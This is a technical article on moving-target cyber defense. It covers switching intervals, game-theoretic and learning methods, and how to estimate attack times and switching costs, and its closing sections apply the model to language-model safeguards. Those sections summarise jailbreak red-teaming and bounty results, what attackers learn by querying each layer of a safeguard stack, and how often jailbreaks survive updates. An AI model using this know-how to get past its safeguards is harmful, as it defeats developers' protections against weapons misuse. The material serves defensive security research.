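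Stackelberg Q-learning did worse than the 2017 program on the larger systems, but it had little training. It ran for 50 episodes of ten steps, which allows 500 updates. Even the smallest of these systems has at least 50,000 combinations of state, defensive choice and attack, so the algorithm tried at most 1 percent of them. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much training the algorithm needs than of how well a fully trained policy would perform.

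The bandit methods may do worse against attackers who are better informed than those in the tests. The most strategic attackers tested responded to how often the defender had used each configuration over all previous rounds, and none of them focused on the configuration in the last round. FPL-MTD tends to keep its current configuration unless another looks better by more than the switching cost, so the attacker in Feng and colleagues' model could easily predict it.

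The defender also has no useful theoretical guarantee. The natural measure is *policy regret*, the defender's shortfall compared with the best single configuration, allowing for how the attacker would have responded to it. Earlier research proved that no algorithm can guarantee that average policy regret per round will shrink toward zero against an attacker who uses information from past rounds. The defender also suffers losses while learning, because early estimates are close to zero and switching costs dominate, so the system may stay in a bad configuration. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest exploring more at the start.

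In Li and Zheng's meta-learning method, the defender first trains on many simulated attackers to find a policy that is easy to adjust, then adapts it to the real attacker using a small number of observations. This avoids relying on fixed type probabilities, which may be wrong. The method works best if the real attacker resembles some of the simulated ones.

### Learning when to switch

A defender can use the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game to choose a switching interval by repeating the training with time steps of different lengths. The payoffs have to change with the length of the step, because an attacker with a working exploit does more harm in a day than in an hour. The earlier formula for expected control time, $E(\tau-\xi)^+$, gives the adjustment. The discount factor has to change too. A factor of 0.8 per hour is about 0.005 per day, so using 0.8 for both would make the defender far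 more patient with daily steps than with hourly ones.

Other methods learn the timing directly. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Their defender sees only some of the attacker's probes and decides at each step whether to reset a server, and which one. Sengupta and Kambhampati object that a strategic attacker can exploit policies learned this way. A later version trains the attacker as well. Each side repeatedly learns a best response to the other's current mix of policies and adds it to its own set of policies, which makes the cycling described above less likely.

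Datar and Dujardin (2025) find that a defender who cannot see whether an attack has succeeded should reset the system once the estimated risk of compromise passes a threshold. This simplifies learning, because the algorithm has to find only the threshold, not a separate action for every possible history. The interval between resets then depends on what the defender observes, as in the Stackelberg-FlipIt game of Sun and colleagues.

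## Measuring the inputs and testing a switching policy

A switching schedule depends on the attack time, the loss rate and the switching cost, whether the defender computes it or learns it in a simulator. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, argues that how often to change a system, and at what cost, still has no tractable formulation. For a single service, the cost-rate formula is tractable enough, but finding trustworthy values for its inputs is harder.

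### Severity scores as inputs

The vulnerability scores in the web-service experiments come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The scores are easy to obtain, but Li and colleagues use them as losses and attack rates, which assumes that a vulnerability scored 10 does twice as much harm per hour as one scored 5, or takes half as long to exploit.

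CVSS scores are better understood as ordinal: they rank vulnerabilities without measuring the distance between them. A contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave considered them fine for ranking but "horrible to perform math on". CERT/CC's *Representing Information*, part of a guide to deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, avoids numerical scores. It argues that numbers are more useful when data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure, and that neither is yet true of vulnerability management.

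The distinction matters because changing the scores can change the best policy even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose two configurations each have one flaw, with scores of 5 and 10, and an attacker has to guess which configuration is running. If the scores measure harm, and the attacker gains what the defender loses, the defender's best mix runs the safer configuration 67 percent of the time. If the worse flaw instead does 20 times as much harm as the other, the ranking is the same, but that share rises to 95 percent.

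The published scores also leave out what a defender most needs to know, which is how the threat changes over time and what the flaw would do to a particular organization. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US database supplies only base metrics, which describe the vulnerability itself. The same flaw therefore has the same base score on a test server and on a payment server, though the loss rates may differ a thousandfold.

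The free weight $\alpha$, which puts switching costs on the same scale as the scores, can determine whether and how often to switch. In the earlier calculation for the 2020 experiments, restoring the system stopped being worthwhile at $\alpha = 0.3$. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the cost-rate formula gives an interval of about half the mean attack time. The scores provide no basis for choosing between these values. A defender who measures losses in dollars per hour and switching costs in dollars doesn't need the weight.

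### Estimating the three numbers

To estimate attack times, a defender can hire a red team (testers who attack the system with permission) and time its attacks on each configuration. Some attempts will run out of time before they succeed, and leaving them out would make attacks look faster than they are. If attack times are exponentially distributed, the standard estimate of the mean is the total time spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes.

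Suppose five teams have 40 hours each. Two break in, after 12 and 30 hours, and the other three fail. The teams have spent 162 hours on two successes, so the estimated mean time to break in is 81 hours. Averaging only the successes would give 21 hours. Even the better estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 22 to 670 hours.

The defender should then switch the configuration and let the successful teams try again with their notes and tools. If an old exploit still works, the switch has not reset the attack. The defender can estimate the survival probability $\rho$ by repeating this test for each pair of configurations.

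The defender has to calculate the loss rate from its own accounts, counting the lost sales, fraud and cleanup work for each additional hour that an intruder stays. The rate should exclude harm done at the moment of entry, such as the theft of a database.

*Operational Cost of Deploying Moving Target Defense Defensive Work Factors*, by Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias, provides a checklist from Sandia National Laboratories for the switching cost. It includes staff time and training, new or upgraded equipment, slower networks and machines, and effects on other services. Only costs that grow with the number of switches belong in $m$. Equipment and training affect whether to adopt the defense, but not how often to switch once it is running.

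The checklist also includes damage to other defenses. An intrusion detector that tracks conversations between machines may fail if one machine appears under several addresses. Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend placing the detector where it sees the unchanged addresses. If that is impossible and the effect is unclear, they would assume the worst, possibly that the detector no longer works at all.

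Side effects like these may explain why few moving-target defenses have spread beyond the laboratory. *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, also from Sandia, identifies memory address randomization as the main exception and suggests that other defenses may break things that users and administrators depend on. The paper's method rates the difficulty of each attack step as low, medium or high, converts the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies them like probabilities. The paper cautions against treating these numbers as literal probabilities, and the same caution applies to severity scores.

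### Switching costs on test networks

Van Leeuwen and colleagues measured how much bandwidth was lost when network addresses changed on a virtual network with ten machines on each side. They ran tests of four and eight minutes and compared each with a network whose addresses stayed fixed. The last column below converts the lost bandwidth into seconds of full-speed transfer per switch.

| Interval | TCP bandwidth, compared with fixed addresses | Transfer time lost per switch |
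|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 71–72% | 2.8–2.9 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 91% | 2.7 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 95–97% | 2.0–2.9 seconds |

TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, lost between two and three seconds of transfer per switch at every interval, so a constant switching cost fits these results well. UDP, which sends data without waiting for confirmation, kept at least 98 percent of its bandwidth even with a switch every 10 seconds. The switching cost therefore depends on the type of traffic. The experiment included no attacks, so its results can be used to estimate $m$ but not to find the best interval.

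The software that performs the switch also affects delay. In *Resource versus Responsiveness*, Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla (2026) ran the same address-changing defense on three controllers, the programs that manage a network's forwarding rules. They emulated 500 machines whose addresses changed every 60 seconds and ran each controller ten times. The first exchange on a new connection took 0.13 milliseconds with OpenDaylight, 0.16 with ONOS and 16 with Ryu.

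Ryu handles one task at a time, so a new connection may have to wait for an address update. In the worst cases, Ryu took about a second to process a request. Adding pauses to the update greatly reduced the longest delays. Ryu also used less than a tenth of the memory of the other two controllers, so it may still suit a small network. Like the Sandia experiment, this one did not test any attacks.

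Replacing a whole platform usually interrupts service for longer. Farhad and colleagues cite a defense that interrupts service for about 11 seconds each time it replaces a virtual machine. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell cite another that moves a running program to a different operating system in about one second.

### Measuring security and disruption together

A switch can be far more disruptive when the network controls machinery. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) emulated a water-treatment plant in 50 half-hour runs. An attacker sent two probes a second to find seven machines among 32 addresses. The researchers also counted how often the water's acidity left its safe range.

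The BALLAST method waits two to ten minutes between address changes. It uses a learned model of the plant to block changes that look unsafe, and it keeps the old addresses working until messages in transit have arrived. The tests compared BALLAST with fixed addresses, with changing addresses every 60 seconds regardless of conditions, and with RL-MTD, an earlier learning method that does not check the state of the plant.

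| Defense | Packets lost | Safety violations in 50 runs | Probes that reached a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses | 0% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Blind change every 60 seconds | 12.3% | 16 | 35.2% |
| RL-MTD | 5.9% | 5 | 12.4% |
| BALLAST | 0.08% | 0 | 14.8% |

The blind schedule changed addresses about 1,500 times and caused roughly one violation per 94 changes. If a violation costs the plant 10,000, this risk alone adds about 107 to the cost of each switch. BALLAST almost eliminated the disruption, but it let slightly more probes through than RL-MTD did because it blocked some changes.

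Part of the security gain from BALLAST and RL-MTD comes from slowing and then blocking anyone who probes unused addresses. Random probes would reach a machine 22 percent of the time, and changing addresses cannot by itself push an attacker below that rate, but both systems did. The comparison has no network that blocks scanners but keeps its addresses fixed, so it can't separate the effect of blocking from the effect of moving.

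In Farhad and colleagues' route-changing experiment, the controller's average processor load rose from 7.6 percent without switching to 11.2 percent with a change every 30 seconds and 14.9 percent with one every 10 seconds. Throughput also improved by up to 31 percent, which the researchers attribute to more direct forwarding rules. A defender could presumably install such rules once, without continuing to switch routes.

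Their attack success rates of 4 to 20 percent are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from a formula rather than a count of successful attacks. The formula assumes the attacker needs 3 seconds to scan the network and 5 to exploit what the scan finds. With a change every 10 seconds, a scan has a $(10-8)/10 = 20$ percent chance of staying valid long enough, so an attack that needs two valid scans succeeds 4 percent of the time. That 4 percent becomes 25 percent if the two steps take 2 and 3 seconds, and zero if they take 3 and 8.

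The overall score that favored short intervals is also flawed because it applies the overhead measured at 30 seconds to every interval. With each interval's own overhead, the 10-second schedule still scores best, but its lead over the 30-second schedule shrinks from 30 percent to 11 percent.

### How more configurations can help the attacker

Anderson and Mitchell show that a moving-target defense can make a system less secure. In their model, the defender rotates among $o$ operating systems and resets the machine every $h$ hours. The attacker has an exploit for any given operating system with probability $e$ and wants $c$ hours of access. After each reset, the attacker has to break in again, and each break-in leads to detection with probability $p$, which ends the campaign. The attacker's chance of success is

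$$a = \big[1-(1-e)^o\big](1-p)^i, \qquad i = \frac{c}{h}\cdot\frac{o}{2}.$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that the attacker can exploit at least one of the operating systems. It rises as the defender adds more systems, while the other term, the chance of avoiding detection through $i$ break-ins, falls. The table uses $e = 0.1$, $p = 0.01$, hourly resets and a 24-hour campaign.

| Operating systems | At least one exploit | No detection | Attacker succeeds |
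|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 89% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 19% | 79% | 15% |
| 6 | 47% | 48% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 30% | 19% |
| 19 | 86% | 10% | 8.7% |

Rotating among six operating systems makes the attacker more than twice as likely to succeed as using only one. The defender needs 19 operating systems before rotation helps. With a reset every half hour, nine are enough, because the attacker has to risk detection more often. The machine with only one operating system also resets on schedule, so the comparison is between numbers of operating systems, not between switching and leaving the system alone.

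Anderson and Mitchell checked the formula with a Petri net, a model of how a process moves between states, and got nearly identical results. Both versions make the same assumptions, so the agreement confirms only the calculation. The factor $o/2$ is especially doubtful. It represents an attacker waiting for a vulnerable operating system to come into use, but waiting requires no extra break-ins. If the attacker needs 24 break-ins regardless of the number of operating systems, the chance of success rises from 8 percent with one operating system to 37 percent with six, and approaches 79 percent as the defender adds more.

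The danger is therefore greatest when an attacker can gather data over several visits. An attacker who needs unbroken control is worse off, because a single operating system they can't exploit interrupts the attack. Before adding a configuration, a defender should ask which attacker is more likely and whether the new configuration is at least as hard to break as the existing ones.

### Reducing movement costs in the SECRYPT study

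*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Optimal Multi-Target Defense Strategies in Programmable Networking* (Kassem, Rifà-Pous and Garcia-Alfaro, SECRYPT 2026) looks for a way to get the same protection with less movement. It considers resources, such as databases, that can move among network nodes. The attacker chooses the node with the most resources on average, so the defender wants to spread them evenly.

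With five resources and three nodes, the uniform random policy moves every resource among all three nodes. Kassem and colleagues instead keep one resource in place and let each of the other four spend five sixths of its time on one node and one sixth on another. Each node still holds 5/3 resources on average. Their measure of movement, which squares the share of time each resource spends away from its main node, falls by 95 percent. Without the squaring, it would fall by 80 percent.

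They compared their method in simulations with two others from 2023. Z. Wang and coauthors' method allocates a limited defensive budget, and Shukla and coauthors' method combines simple placement rules with an equilibrium calculation. With ten nodes, the new method cost about 10 percent less than Wang's and 20 percent less than Shukla's. With 40 nodes, its lead over Wang's method narrowed, while the cost of Shukla's method doubled.

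The simulations assume that the defender knows the inputs accurately, but inputs such as the switching cost are hard to measure. Kassem and colleagues set the switching cost to 1/4 by dividing 10 minutes of server downtime by 40 minutes of configuration work. Their source gives a range of 40 to 60 minutes for configuration work, so the ratio could as easily be 1/6. More importantly, the model compares the switching cost with the harm from an attack, and neither downtime nor configuration time measures that harm.

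The model also does not include any benefit from making an attacker's knowledge out of date. If the number of resources is a multiple of the number of nodes, its solution for minimizing the attack's impact places the same number on each node and never moves them. The study is therefore more useful for deciding where to put resources than how often to switch.

### Testing a policy before using it

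Before adopting a policy, a defender should recompute it across the plausible range of each input. In the red-team example, with a loss rate of 1,000 an hour and a switching cost of 4,000, the estimated mean attack time of 81 hours gives a best interval of 28.6 hours. The next table shows how much an error in that estimate can matter by comparing this schedule with the best one for other true means.

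| True mean attack time | Best interval | Cost per hour, best interval | Cost per hour, 28.6-hour interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Never switch | 1,000 | 1,070 |
| 10 hours | 13.8 hours | 748 | 810 |
| 22 hours | 17 hours | 539 | 580 |
| 81 hours | 28.6 hours | 297 | 297 |
| 670 hours | 76 hours | 107 | 161 |

Across the confidence interval for the mean attack time, the best switching interval ranges from 17 to 76 hours. Planning for a mean attack time of 81 hours raises the cost by 8 percent if the true mean is 22 hours and by 50 percent if it is 670 hours. Faster attacks don't always call for faster switching. With these costs, as the mean attack time falls, the best interval shortens to about 13 hours and then lengthens again. Once the mean attack time drops to 4 hours, switching is no longer worthwhile. The defender should also test other values of the loss rate and the switching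 cost, separately and together, because errors in several inputs can add up.

For each set of inputs, the test should require the policy to beat no switching, the uniform random policy, and restoring the same configuration to a clean copy. Each alternative that uses an interval should run at the interval that works best for it. All the systems should have the same monitoring, blocking and forwarding rules. Otherwise, the measured benefit of switching will include gains from differences in those rules.

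The simulated attacker has to adapt its attacks to the final policy. If the defender always ran PostgreSQL, a real attacker would switch to PostgreSQL injections, so a test against recorded MySQL injections would wrongly make that policy look perfect. If the simulated attacker learns by trial and error, its training should continue until its attacks stop improving.

Another check is to vary what the attacker knows. Most models assume that the current configuration is hidden, but Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, found that response times can reveal it. They rotated a service among four versions of Python on Amazon's cloud. One version responded about 0.38 milliseconds more slowly than the rest, enough for an attacker in the same cloud region to recognize it.

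They also tested 27 combinations of web server, Python version and database. An attacker who could detect timing differences of about a millisecond could narrow these to nine, and one who could detect a tenth of a millisecond could narrow them to three. Longer intervals between switches make this easier because the attacker can average more measurements. If random delays vary by 0.1 milliseconds, averaging 100 probes can reveal differences of about 0.01 milliseconds.

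The effect on cost can be large. In the earlier example with two configurations and a switching cost of 12,000, the defender's cost was 374 an hour even if the attacker always learned the previous configuration. If the attacker can identify the current configuration immediately, the cost rises to 412 and the second configuration no longer helps.

Finally, the defender should test what happens if exploits survive a switch. Suppose the mean attack time is 81 hours, half of all exploits survive each switch, and the attacker always has one ready to try. The 28.6-hour schedule then costs 719 an hour instead of 297. Lengthening the interval to 43 hours lowers this only to 705. If more than about 95 percent of exploits survive, switching isn't worthwhile at any interval.

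## Estimating attack times and switching costs for language-model safeguards

Deployed language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also have defenses that their developers can keep changing. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers that screen questions and answers, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. These layers make up the model's *safeguard stack*. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past them. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that gets the model to answer most requests in a forbidden area, such as biological weapons.

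A universal jailbreak corresponds to a working exploit in the models described earlier. The attack time $\xi$ is the time needed to find one, $m$ is the cost of changing the stack, and $\rho$ is the chance that the jailbreak still works after the change. Developers and government testers have published many figures for attack time, but far fewer for the other two.

### What counts as a configuration

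A configuration is one complete setting of the stack. The developer can change one part and keep the rest.

| Part of the stack | What an attacker learns by querying | What a change leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before each conversation) | Which requests the instructions rule out | The model and the classifiers |
| Threshold (the score at which a classifier blocks an exchange) | How suspicious an exchange can look and still pass | The score of each exchange |
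| Classifier version | What the classifier overlooks | The model's own refusals |
| Refusal training | Which requests the model itself will answer | Classifiers that don't read the model's internals |
| Routing between models | Which model is easiest to jailbreak | Each model's weaknesses |
| Account limits | What one account may still do | The attacker's other accounts |

A new threshold stops only jailbreaks whose scores fall between the old and new values. A new classifier can stop more, but only if it makes different mistakes from the old one.

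Models and safeguards can change separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the safeguards from the previous versions. Defenders and attackers therefore can't tell from a new model name whether the model, the safeguards, or both have changed.

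Changing the stack can end an attacker's access, but it cannot take back answers the attacker already has. If one answer is enough to do the harm, evicting the attacker afterwards is useless, as it was with the stolen customer database. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assumes that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, cutting off access partway through would still prevent some of the harm.

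### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by posing as an attacker. AISI reports that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares attacks on two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. An attack succeeded if the model complied with a high share of requests it had been trained to refuse, whether or not its answers were accurate.

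The increase does not apply to all models or subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker puts the time at about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others, and at about 10 minutes for less heavily defended kinds of request. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. AISI found that scores on a test of graduate-level science explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness, and it attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defenses.

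Attack times for cybersecurity requests have also been short. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing, often within hours.

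Unlike an outside attacker, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably take longer than AISI did, although nobody has published a comparison of the same team with and without this access.

The results for GPT-6 Astra look better for the defender. Four private red-teaming organizations, which could see where in the stack each request was blocked, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required an attack to unlock forbidden behavior and leave the model able to do the task well. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and then added defenses against them. OpenAI doesn't state how many hours the four organizations spent, so their results can't be used to estimate the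 attack time.

### Estimates from bounty programs

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which pays outsiders to attack its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The oldest checks questions and answers separately. The *exchange classifier* reads each answer together with its question. The *two-stage cascade* screens every exchange with a small classifier and sends the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, and combines the probe's score with the better classifier's.

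Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

| Version | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Attacks that answered all eight |
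|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None in the program |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None |

These hours come from successful attackers only. The production version's one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, but its attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. The method used earlier for the red-team tests therefore gives a mean of 1,736 hours. With only one success, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours. For an attack that answers all eight questions, the same data suggest a mean of at least 580 hours, with 95 percent confidence.

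Attackers differ in skill, which those estimates don't account for. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. If a few experts can break a system in 100 hours and everyone else fails indefinitely, the average time for the whole group is inaccurate for both. The prize may also have been too small to attract the best attackers. The maximum was $35,000, which is at most about $60 an hour if a full success takes at least 580 hours.

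The improvement from one version to the next is also uncertain. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12 percent. The tests also differed, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the prize and gave later attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics.

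Attack time may be better measured in queries than in hours if the developer monitors accounts. The production campaign averaged nearly two queries a minute. A real attacker making 198,000 attempts would have to spread them over accounts that the developer can restrict or ban.

### What counts as success, and whose time counts

A jailbreak can make a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. OpenAI's best automated attack barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, which makes an hour of access worth far more to the attacker than in the Claude tests. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it.

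Public claims of a jailbreak can be hard to use as data on attack times. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Before release, the company had run a bounty program of more than 1,000 hours that produced no universal jailbreak, according to XOOMAR on the developer site DEV. Depending on what counts as a jailbreak, the attack time for this model was either very short or longer than the whole program.

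Automation makes expert hours a less meaningful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Computing time is an unreliable substitute. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and the best one it found succeeded on 10 percent of tasks before OpenAI added further defenses. AISI's experts, who had unusual access, often found universal jailbreaks within hours.

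The switching models also need attack times in calendar time rather than working hours. One person working 40 hours a week would take 43 weeks to reach 1,736 hours, while a hundred people each working ten hours a week would reach that total in 12 days. If the first person to succeed publishes the jailbreak, the defender has to plan for the group's combined speed.

### Cheap and expensive changes

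Changes to prompts and rules take the least work. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) classes system-prompt safeguards and filters that detect or alter suspicious prompts as prompt-level defenses. It points out that these defenses work with any model, which makes them practical to update as attacks change. The method in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) keeps a list of safety rules outside the model and adds to it after each observed jailbreak attempt, without any retraining.

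Changing a classifier takes more work, but less than changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. To cover a new threat, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier.

Linear probes need even less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a small unit of text), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Training a probe is so efficient that they could test several variants at once, so a developer could keep a supply of different probes ready. However, a probe depends on one model's internal activity, and OpenAI has to train and tune its own activation classifiers separately for each model. Switching models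 therefore also means replacing these classifiers.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) find in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, that retraining a model to change what it refuses adds little overhead to each answer but requires substantial computing, expertise and good data for every model. Many alternatives avoid these upfront requirements by running extra checks on each request.

The cost of running a safeguard is not included in $m$, and neither are the equipment and training costs in the Sandia checklist. The original Constitutional Classifiers increased computing costs by 23 percent. In the later comparison, the production version needed 3.5 percent as much computing as Anthropic's implementation of the older design. The reduction makes safeguards cheaper to run, but it lowers the cost of a switch only where the old and new versions have to run side by side.

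### Testing and wrongful refusals

For many changes, testing probably takes more time and money than making the change. Anthropic ran the production version of its safeguard on real traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, blocking nothing but recording what it would have blocked. Private testing of GPT-5.6 lasted more than a month. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of that model would have cost about $700,000. A developer would not repeat all of this testing for a new threshold, but would probably repeat much of it for a retrained model.

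Even if testing a configuration takes a month, a developer could switch more often by testing several in advance and rotating among them. The switching cost would then be small, but the developer would have to maintain and retest the whole set.

Skipping the tests is risky because a switch can create a new weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks even when the classifier works, and they recommend testing the system end to end. The expected harm from such a bug belongs in $m$, like the safety violations at the water-treatment plant.

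The other main cost is refusing legitimate users. The original classifiers refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, while the production version flagged 0.05 percent. On a service with a million daily exchanges, refusals would fall from 3,800 to 500 a day. Some of these refusals are correct, so the figures are upper limits on the number of mistakes.

A stricter configuration usually refuses more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a set of biology requests. Astra refused more of the harmful requests than Sol did (82.9 versus 66.2 percent), but also more of the harmless ones (4.7 versus 1 percent). These extra refusals continue for as long as the stricter configuration is in use, so they resemble a difference in running costs between configurations more than a one-time switching cost.

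Security professionals lose the most because their work looks like an attack. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing and bug hunting until it could better identify legitimate users. OpenAI offers vetted defenders a more permissive configuration. In tests that asked GPT-6 Astra to demonstrate that a vulnerability is exploitable, the model completed 92 percent of requests with this configuration and 2.4 percent with the standard safeguards.

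The effect of changing a threshold depends on the classifier's position in the stack. In Anthropic's production version, a probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier. Making the probe stricter mainly adds computing, because it passes exchanges on instead of refusing them, while a stricter final decision turns more users away.

### How quickly developers have changed their safeguards

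Developers can fix specific weaknesses within weeks. Private testing of GPT-5.6 began on June 3, 2026. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards during the test and had addressed all the testers' findings by launch. After AISI broke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated that model's safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

New designs take longer. The paper on the original Constitutional Classifiers came out a year before the paper on their production successor. Some layers also stay the same across several models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models released after GPT-6 Astra, use the safeguards OpenAI described for GPT-5.6. Developers change something often, but no published schedule shows them replacing a whole safeguard stack at regular intervals.

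### How often an attack survives a change

OpenAI publishes something close to a measurement of $\rho$. It runs fixed sets of jailbreaks against successive models and reports the percentage of attacks that fail. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives the attack success rate.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 2.7% | 14.2% |
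| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 1.8% | 18.7% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 8.5% | 20.2% |

OpenAI does not report which individual attacks survived the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but if every model faced the same attacks once, the totals limit how many could have stopped working. For high-risk biology, 88.5 percent of attacks worked on GPT-5.5, and only 5.8 percent failed on GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if all of those failed attacks had worked on GPT-5.5, at least 82.7 of the 88.5 percentage points survived, so $\rho$ was at least 0.93 and the move stopped very few of the attacks that had worked.

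By contrast, only 2.7 percent of the same attacks worked on GPT-6 Astra, so at most about 3 percent of those that had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol can have still worked after the move. For cybersecurity, the upper limit is 21 percent. For a move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, the upper limits are 15 percent for high-risk biology and 49 percent for cybersecurity.

The survival probability therefore depends on what the developer changes as well as on whether the model is new. OpenAI credits new training methods for GPT-6 Astra's better refusals of cyber requests, which is a lasting improvement rather than an effect of switching. If a service rotated between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the old attacks would work again whenever it returned to GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the weaker model may be better than switching equally between the two, as with the configurations that took 10 and 40 hours to break.

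The scores are also weak evidence about a complete stack, because the improvement OpenAI describes is in the model's own refusals, and a jailbreak has to get past the classifiers too. If a switch replaces one layer, a jailbreak that worked before the switch only has to get past the replacement, because it already gets past the other layers.

Replacing several layers at once works best if the layers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely about which exchanges were suspicious than two separate classifiers did. Switching between a probe and a classifier should therefore stop more jailbreaks than switching between two similar classifiers, although they did not test this. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for a similar reason.

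### Old jailbreaks and new variations

When a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can reduce $\rho$ for that attack to close to zero. The success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 fell from 10 percent to 0 after further defenses. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced any successful exploits.

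But the attacker may need little time to find a replacement jailbreak. During testing of GPT-5.6, AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI broke it again in the next round. AISI expected more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks even after the last fixes. These rounds come closest to directly measuring the attack time after a switch, which was often only hours for experts with inside information.

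Experience also carries over after a switch. OpenAI prefers to work with the same private testers over many launches because they don't have to start from scratch with each model. Criminals who attack one model after another presumably have the same advantage. A defender who measures only whether an old prompt still works will therefore overestimate how much a switch sets the attacker back, as in the earlier MySQL injection example.

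Attacks found on one system can also work on another. AISI's 10-minute success used a vulnerability that was already public. Xu and colleagues say that evaluations of jailbreaks often overlook properties such as transfer between models, so testers would need to record transfer routinely to provide better data on $\rho$.

### Tests of moving-target defenses for language models

Researchers have tried moving-target defenses on language models. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed an early version that drew on answers from several models instead of one. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes two forms: choosing at random which of several models answers a query, and changing a model's parameters or internal representations as it runs. The survey lists the computation required as a drawback.

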